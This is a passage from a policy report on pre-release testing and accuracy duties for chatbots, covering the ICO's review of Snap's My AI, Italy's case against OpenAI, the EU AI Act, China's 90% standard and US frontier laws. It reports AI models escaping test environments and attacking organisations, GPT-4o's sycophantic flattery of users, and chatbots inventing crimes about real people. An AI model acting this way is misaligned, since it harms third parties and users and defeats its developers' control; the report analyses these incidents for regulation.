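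Snap wrote three more versions of its assessment by the end of May 2023. In October the ICO issued a preliminary notice giving its provisional view that Snap had not completed a compliant assessment before releasing My AI. The ICO proposed ordering Snap to stop using UK users' personal data for My AI until Snap produced one.

The ICO provisionally found fault with all four required elements. Snap had not clearly described how it used conversations for advertising, or what sensitive data users were likely to share. It had not considered how the information people would disclose to generative AI differed from what they would type into a search box. Its risk table gave one-word ratings for likelihood and severity without reasons. Snap also claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking conversations, but did not describe them.

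Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users were aged 13 to 17. In its first two assessments, Snap said the risks would be "compounded" for this age group but listed no extra measures to protect them.

All four assessments also rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". On its face, that rating required Snap to consult the ICO before the release, which Snap had not done. Snap replied that the rating was a clerical error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had concluded at meetings between 22 and 24 February that the risk was medium, and that nobody had noticed the mistake as it passed from one version to the next. The ICO pointed out that Snap's account contained inconsistencies and that an error "of this importance" had survived four versions of a process Snap called rigorous, but it accepted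 the explanation.

Snap submitted a fifth version on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the first release. It traced the data step by step between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertising, and gave retention periods, such as 180 days for the technical data attached to users' questions. Snap analysed seven general risks, including misleading answers and the use of information about people who had never used My AI, and explained which alternative safeguards it had rejected. ItLooked at teenagers separately. For example, it rated the risk of their seeing age-inappropriate content as high before its safeguards and medium after them.

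In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version of Snap's risk assessment complied and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The decision covers Snap's position on 22 November 2023, so the ICO never made a final finding that the assessment at launch was unlawful. It did call the earlier assessments "cursory", which gives other companies some indication of what it would reject. The ICO (2024) described the investigation as a "warning shot for industry" and told organisations to assess risks rigorously before bringing products to market. But Snap kept My AI available throughout and paid no fine, so other companies might conclude that they can wait to complete an assessment until a regulator asks for it.

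The ICO also did not endorse Snap's conclusions. Snap argued, for instance, that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with other online services. The ICO accepted this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, without deciding whether its argument was reasonable. A company can therefore comply with Article 35 even if nobody outside it has checked whether its risk ratings are right.

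### Italy's decision against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than the ICO by fining OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates the announcement to 20 December. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It had temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It suspended the ban that April on conditions that included a privacy notice and a way for people to object to OpenAI's use of their data.

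Two of the alleged breaches concerned preparation. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), or Court of Rome, summarised them in its later judgment. According to the Garante, OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it started processing personal data, and had not set up a system to verify users' ages. The other alleged breaches concerned OpenAI's privacy policy, its failure to notify the Garante of the bug and its failure to run an earlier information campaign as ordered.

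The first allegation shows how Article 5(2), which makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance, works in practice. OpenAI needed a document from before the processing began to show that it had already chosen a legal basis. The Garante did not have to prove that no legal basis could exist.

The impact assessment OpenAI gave the Garante was written too late to serve that purpose. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI dated the assessment 19 May 2023 and its first draft 24 February 2023, and even the draft came almost three months after ChatGPT's release. Yet the court did not list Article 35 or accuracy among the breaches, although false information about people was one of the concerns that had led the Garante to investigate. So even at its strongest, the Italian decision supported a duty to prepare before processing personal data,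 not a duty to measure accuracy before release.

The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the regulator of the EU country where it has its main or only establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened its sanctions procedure a month earlier, but the court held that it should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

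The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before February 2024, and said it had already sent Ireland the material on continuing ones. This argument fits pre-release duties, because a company that starts processing without a legal basis has already missed its deadline on the first day. But the court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which pending cases move to the new lead regulator. According to the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court also objected that the Garante's approach would make jurisdiction depend on the nature of the breach, which a regulator can establish only by examining the merits of the case.

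The annulment removed the fine and the information campaign. The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it neither upheld the Garante's allegations nor cleared OpenAI of them. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to pursue the allegations. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court's full reasons became available on 28 May 2026. No appeal appears to have been reported by early December.

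Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, called the Italian decision the only final GDPR enforcement action covering the period when companies first released generative AI to the public. Its author thought the Garante's findings were difficult to contest on the merits, and that the 2023 ban had more practical effect than the fine because OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks.

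The ruling weakens enforcement of pre-release duties against companies from outside the EU. Such a company can release a model, face investigations by several national regulators, and then move all the pending cases to one country by opening an establishment there. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to escape the Garante, since it founded the Irish subsidiary six days before the ban. But the regulator that takes over a case may have to judge, years later, what the company had prepared before releasing the model.

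On 9 July 2026 the Garante announced a fine of €158,000 for another developer, Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news-agency report, the faults included a late impact assessment and weak protection for minors. The fine is small, but the Garante treated lateness as a breach, whereas the ICO made no final finding of that kind against Snap.

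### A developer's release process and two voluntary standards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated to version 2 in April 2025, sets out a formal procedure for some release decisions. Staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. They report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. OpenAI has also committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning.

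This covers the last two rows of the table of structures, since it identifies an approver and creates a record. But the three areas do not include accuracy about people, so a chatbot could pass every test in the framework and still invent criminal records for private individuals. OpenAI measures hallucinations and publishes the results in its system cards, but the framework does not make release depend on those results.

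The *Generative AI Profile*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024, comes closer to requiring an accuracy baseline, though it is voluntary. It supplements NIST's general framework for managing AI risks and lists hallucination, which it calls confabulation, among twelve risks of generative AI. Its many suggested actions include setting minimum performance thresholds and reviewing them when deciding whether to deploy a system. It also warns against inferring a system's general performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile does not set the thresholds itself, so a developer could still choose low ones.

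ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires senior managers to assign responsibilities, and the organisation to assess its systems' impacts on people, ensure that staff are competent, keep documents and audit itself. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, which is not possible with the NIST profile.

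| | OpenAI's framework | NIST profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The chief executive or a designated person, with board oversight | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |
| What the decision depends on | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | Thresholds the organisation sets, which can include accuracy | Requirements the organisation sets |
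| Outside check | None required for each release | None required | Optional certification of the management system |

An ISO certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, but not that a particular model is accurate, because the standard sets no error rate. Following an industry standard also would not excuse a breach of PIPEDA. For accuracy, a developer would do best to combine OpenAI's named decision-maker, NIST's threshold and ISO's requirement to keep documents that an auditor can inspect.

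### Can these structures become paperwork?

Critics worry that companies will fill in forms to satisfy a regulator and then release what they had already planned to. Snap's early assessments lend some support to this concern. The company dated the first one three days before the release, gave one-word ratings and copied a serious error into three later versions. Anyone using the document to decide whether My AI was safe for teenagers should have questioned the words "high" and "accepted".

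Documents can also stop matching the product. Snap's first three assessments relied on a notice that told users not to share sensitive information with My AI. Snap later moved that instruction to a support page without explaining why in those assessments, even though there was evidence that users were sharing such information.

However, the ICO found these problems because Snap had a written risk assessment, even though it was a poor one. The ICO could compare successive versions, check them against the app and ask why a "high" risk had not led to a consultation. Its questions also led Snap to change the product. In December 2023 Snap revised the notice that users see when they first open My AI, and it later told the ICO that parents could switch the chatbot off on their teenagers' accounts.

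Snap's assessment was useful only once the ICO had it. Snap declined an informal request for it, calling it a "live document", and at first redacted three of the versions. The ICO had to issue a formal notice, and it received complete copies on 5 June 2023, more than three months after the first release. Quebec's act and the GDPR do not generally require companies to file their assessments with a regulator or publish them, so most may never be read by anyone outside the company.

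Snap explained its error through an executive, who later testified that staff had reached a different conclusion from the one in the written record. The ICO preferred the testimony. It may have been right to, but if companies can routinely correct their records from memory, a record made before release loses much of its value. Minutes of the February meetings, approved at the time, would have been better evidence for both Snap and the ICO.

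The Canadian regulators had less evidence when they examined ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had no general accuracy assessment to give them, and they quoted a cofounder's remark to the press about why the company went ahead. A record of the decision, whether it helped or hurt OpenAI's case, would have let the regulators check which tests the company ran and what it concluded from them. Both models have since been retired, so users and outside researchers can no longer run the missing tests themselves.

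## Which laws prescribe tests before release, and what do they ask for?

Privacy law leaves the choice of tests to the developer. AI-specific laws cover testing in more detail, but the main ones in the European Union, China and the United States focus on catastrophic risks, prohibited content and documentation. None of these requires the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to measure, before release, how accurate the chatbot's statements about people are.

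Of the rules compared below, only China's set a numerical pass mark for a model's outputs, and it limits harmful content rather than false content in general. The American laws define a frontier model as one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power.

| Law | Who it covers | What the developer must test or assess | Pass mark | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
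| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source ones | No particular test, but it must document its tests and their results | None | Authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, including through adversarial testing | None | AI Office | Same as Article 53 |
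| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level, with no number | Customers, in the instructions for use | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's Interim Measures and standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | 31 kinds of content risk | 90% of sampled outputs free of those risks | Regulators, when the provider files the service | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
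| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | The developer sets its own thresholds | The public, in summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | The developer sets its own thresholds | The public, in summary | $1 million for a first violation |
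| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, with a safety framework and yearly outside audits required from 2028 | The developer sets its own thresholds | The public, in summary, and state authorities | Civil penalties |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act regulates most generative models as general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the current text, requires a provider to keep technical documentation of its model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The provider must show this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information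 to understand its capabilities and limitations, but it only has to give the public a summary of the training content.

Article 53 does not list the tests a provider must run. A developer that has tested its model only on mathematics, coding and summarising documents can describe those tests truthfully, and the article does not expressly require it to add one on biographies. However, the AI Office could notice the omission and ask about it, which the Canadian regulators could not do before ChatGPT's release.

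Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to *Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the provision, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

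A regulator would have trouble showing that false statements about people are a systemic risk. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* does include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and a popular chatbot could repeat a false accusation to thousands of users. But the definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Weaker models also invent facts about people, often at higher rates, so a provider could argue that this risk does not come from advanced capabilities.

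The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the practical detail. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply, and those that don't must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under the code's safety chapter, a provider of a model with systemic risk must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version.

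The provider must describe the model, its evaluations and its safeguards in the model report. It must also justify its conclusion that the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and explain how it decided to go ahead. The report is similar to the record of a release decision that Canadian regulators lacked for OpenAI.

The code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

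- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk. They must also look for other systemic risks, but the code does not require them to measure how often a model is wrong about individuals.

### What the AI Office has enforced so far

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The European Union's implementing rules allow the Commission to access a model through a programming interface, to access its source code, and to appoint independent experts. The AI Office could therefore run its own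 tests instead of relying on the provider's results.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler says the requests show that the office expects companies to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was demanding information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

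A second round followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

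Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to such research. The Commission could cite Article 55, which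 mentions risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release.

The breadth of the exemption will affect every duty to test before release. If it is broad, the AI Office can examine what a provider has documented by the day of release but has little power over the provider's conduct during development. A narrower exemption would let the office intervene while the provider can still change the model's training.

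The Commission has been more forceful in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". "Fully" was an exaggeration, since the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. None of the questions that news outlets have reported concerned accuracy about people.

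### The postponed duty of accuracy

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the AI Act's most direct accuracy requirement. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout their life cycle, and providers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring people's credit, according to the overview in the Commission's *AI Act*. These resemble the uses that most worried the Canadian regulators.

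Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems before placing them on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. Providers set these metrics and thresholds themselves, but must do so before testing.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's legislators explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Those standards matter because Article 15 does not define a method of measurement and only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies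 legal shortcomings in the requirements for robustness and cybersecurity.

The delay also creates a lasting exemption for some systems. If a company releases a CV-sorting tool in January 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the company significantly changes its design after the rules take effect. The same tool released in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

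Even then, Article 15 would not necessarily produce an accuracy baseline for personal information. The provider of a CV-sorting tool might report how often its rankings match those of experienced recruiters, but a tool could do well on that measure while falsely stating that one applicant in fifty had been dismissed from a job. A general-purpose chatbot that a recruiter consults informally would probably not be a high-risk system unless its provider intended it for hiring.

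### China's 90% rule

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that would have strictly required generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer of a language model could have met that standard. The final Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable.

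The measures also require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports this filing process. In the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard contains two numerical limits:

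- A provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use the source.
- At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed safety risks.

The 90% applies to the model's outputs before any filter blocks or changes them, so users may see a smaller share of risky answers. Testers use banks of questions designed to provoke such answers. A forerunner of the standard, translated into English by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had one bank for generated content and another for questions the model should or should not refuse.

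Suppose a tester asks a new chatbot 1,000 questions from the bank. If 60 answers contain a listed risk, the qualified rate is 94% and the model passes. If 120 do, the rate is 88% and it fails. If another 200 answers in the first case contained harmless-looking mistakes, such as the wrong university in someone's biography, the rate would still be 94%, because the test counts only listed risks, which exclude most ordinary errors.

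Some false statements about people, such as an invented bribery conviction, would probably count as failures, because the forerunner's list of risks included damage to a person's reputation. The list also included inaccurate content, but only for specialised services such as medical information.

Models near the pass mark can pass or fail by chance. A model whose true rate is 89% has about a one in six chance of passing a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. If the developer can try three times with fresh samples and keep the best score, the chance rises to about 42%. A pass mark therefore needs a rule on repeat attempts.

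The standard sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors and make content conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That might help with questions about physics or history, but there is no mainstream perception of most facts about private individuals, such as where they went to school.

Another clause could make answers about such people less accurate. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to elicit illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". A developer could reasonably treat "I have no information about this person" as an answer, but if a tester counted it as a refusal, the developer would have a reason to train the model to guess.

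The standard is also weaker than its wording suggests. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, although providers have good reason to follow it, since it supports the official filing process. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

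### Frontier laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also publish a framework that explains how they test for these risks and decide whether to release a model. The framework must describe the thresholds they use, but the law does not set any.

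SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A false biography would fall well outside that definition even if it ruined someone's career. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

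New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, says developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of such models, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

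Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied on developers' own reports. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) adds that a developer must publish a redacted audit report and keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

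The audits are limited as a form of pre-release testing. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the audits are annual, a developer could release a model in February and not face an audit that covers it until the following winter. Auditors check whether a company complied with the act and its own framework, so they have no reason to examine biographies if neither mentions them.

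The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that those auditors might apply are not due until 31 January 2027. The accord could lead to better testing, but a company that breaks its commitments does not face the fines available under the state laws.

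### Where false statements about people fall

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot that gives wrong answers to 30% of questions about private individuals. Most of the errors are wrong employers or universities, and a few are invented criminal convictions.

Under the AI Act, the developer should record the 30% in its technical documentation, but only if it has measured it. A duty to document results without a duty to run a particular test can discourage testing, because a bad result creates evidence that a regulator may later request. The invented convictions would probably count as failures under the Chinese pass mark, but a question bank built around 31 content risks might contain few questions about private individuals. None of these errors would qualify as catastrophic under the American laws. Under these AI-specific rules, the developer could release the chatbot in all three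 places.

This is partly deliberate. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so its drafters could assume that data protection authorities would deal with false personal information. But the GDPR does not specify a test either, so a developer can have complete documentation under the AI Act without knowing whether it complies with the GDPR's accuracy principle.

One recent EU rule protects identifiable people before release. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited providers from placing on the market some systems that can generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and other systems if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the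 art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk.

A provider can hardly demonstrate that without testing, and the ban's preamble recognises red-teaming as a legitimate reason to try to generate abuse material where national law permits it. Lawmakers could take the same approach to false accusations by prohibiting the release of a chatbot that foreseeably and repeatedly invents crimes about named people unless its developer has adequate safeguards. Testing for this would be harder, because a tester can usually recognise a prohibited image by looking at it but must check an alleged conviction against records.

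### Should the law set a pass mark?

If the law set a fixed pass mark, developers would know before release what they had to achieve, which would answer the objection that regulators judge them in hindsight. Developers could not quietly relax their own targets as a launch date approached, and a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. Regulators with few technical staff could also check a percentage more easily than a 200-page risk assessment.

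Pass marks would also reduce the law's dependence on developers' own judgment. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results. Outside testing is simpler when everyone agrees in advance on what counts as a failure, though their proposal does not depend on a fixed pass mark.

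The accuracy a model needs depends on its use. A 95% accuracy threshold would be needlessly strict for wedding speeches and far too lenient for checking criminal records. If lawmakers set the threshold for the most sensitive use, they might keep useful products off the market, but if they set it for ordinary conversation, a developer could cite a pass as proof that its model was good enough for a landlord to use.

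The choice of measure causes another problem. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions about private individuals:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Model B | 300 | 20 | 680 |

If the law requires 50% of answers to be correct, Model A passes and Model B fails, although A makes 20 times as many false statements. A 5% cap on wrong answers would reverse these results, but a model that declined every question would also pass. A workable rule would need both a cap on false answers and a minimum of useful ones, and the minimum might apply only to questions about well-documented people.

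Developers would also optimise for whatever test the law prescribed. The Chinese standard suggests using the bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but if the retest uses the same questions, its score will overstate how well the model handles new ones. The standard tells providers to keep updating the bank, which reduces the problem. An independent tester with private questions would reduce it further.

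Even the Chinese drafters, who set numerical standards for illegal content, did not set one for accuracy. A single legal pass mark for all personal information would probably influence developers' choice of test questions more than it would protect the people described in the answers. The approach in Article 9 of the AI Act is better suited to general-purpose chatbots. The developer chooses thresholds for each main use and group of people before testing, and must defend them afterwards. To make this an effective constraint, an outsider would have to see when the developer set the thresholds and select at least some of the test questions.

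A fixed limit is easier to justify for a few grave errors, such as falsely stating as fact that a real person has committed a crime. The acceptable rate of these errors depends much less on what a chatbot is used for, because almost no factual use benefits from them. Lawmakers could, for example, require evidence that a model makes false accusations in fewer than 0.1% of trials designed to provoke them. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 trials with no false accusations, which would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

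## Is correcting errors after launch enough?

Few laws prescribe an accuracy test, so a developer may prefer to release its model first and correct errors as they are found. The Canadian regulators called this a remedial approach, and they made their accountability finding against OpenAI partly because it relied on this approach. No test finds every error, so developers will always need to correct some after release. But correction works best on errors that users can recognise and that the developer could not have foreseen. False statements about people are usually errors that the developer could have foreseen and that users cannot recognise.

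### The case for learning from real use

Before a release, a developer has to guess what people will ask. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. Tests based on the previous year's conversations would have covered that use poorly.

Tests also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million answers, a test of 5,000 answers has about a 0.5% chance of including it. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce the fault about 100 times daily, so its developer could learn of it within hours.

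Developers can limit the harm from unforeseen faults by releasing a model gradually. OpenAI first gives a new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and patterns of use. If the new version does badly, most users never see it.

Delay can also do harm when models are improving quickly. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its predecessor, o3, on the company's tests. If OpenAI had spent another six months testing the new model, its users would have spent those months with the less accurate one. This is a good argument for releasing a replacement promptly, but a weaker one for a first release such as ChatGPT's in November 2022, when no users were relying on an older version.

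### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty update shows how fast a developer can correct a model and what its tests can miss. The update, released in April 2025, made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

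| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

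The update's numbers were good, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the problem, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

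Five days is fast, so a developer could fairly cite the episode as evidence that correction works. But users could recognise the flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI had an earlier version to restore. A user who reads a false biography of a stranger may not notice the errors, and a developer releasing its first chatbot has no earlier version to restore.

The A/B test also failed to limit the harm, because OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. The same measure would miss many false statements about people, because someone who asks about a neighbour and gets a detailed, confident but false answer may well give it a thumbs-up.

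OpenAI also disclosed that it had been using its tests for hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". After the withdrawal, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to explain known limitations when announcing updates.

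OpenAI's promise to block releases is voluntary, and the company did not say what hallucination rate would lead it to block one. By making the promise, OpenAI still concedes much of the regulators' argument, because a company has to measure hallucinations before it can delay a release over them.

### Why many false claims go unreported

OpenAI knew before it released ChatGPT that its models could make false statements, so it did not need real use to reveal the problem. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners noted that the company had responded to some harmful statements after the media reported them. But OpenAI gave the regulators no assurance that similar statements were unlikely in future.

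A developer can correct a false claim only if someone notices it and complains. But the user may believe it, and the person it describes may never have used the chatbot. The user may have copied the claim into an email or a tenant's file, where the developer cannot correct it. Other websites had likewise copied the Russmedia advertisement before it was removed.

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people of serious misconduct in its first month. If 5% of them find out and half of those complain, the developer receives 25 complaints. If it can confirm the identity of 20 complainants, it can correct 20 of the 1,000 cases, or 2%. Answering complaints in an hour instead of a week would not help the other 980. If the developer had found the problem before release and halved the error rate, it would have spared about 500 of the 1,000.

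### A wrong birth date and a false murder story

Even people who discover a false claim can have trouble getting it corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian activist and lawyer Max Schrems (Fortune, *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024), complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for him instead of declining to answer.

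According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), a man asked OpenAI to correct or erase the false birthday ChatGPT gave for him, and the company replied that it could not correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would have blocked all information about him.

noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, this time in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) says the invented story contained the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. These details would make the story more convincing to someone who knew him.

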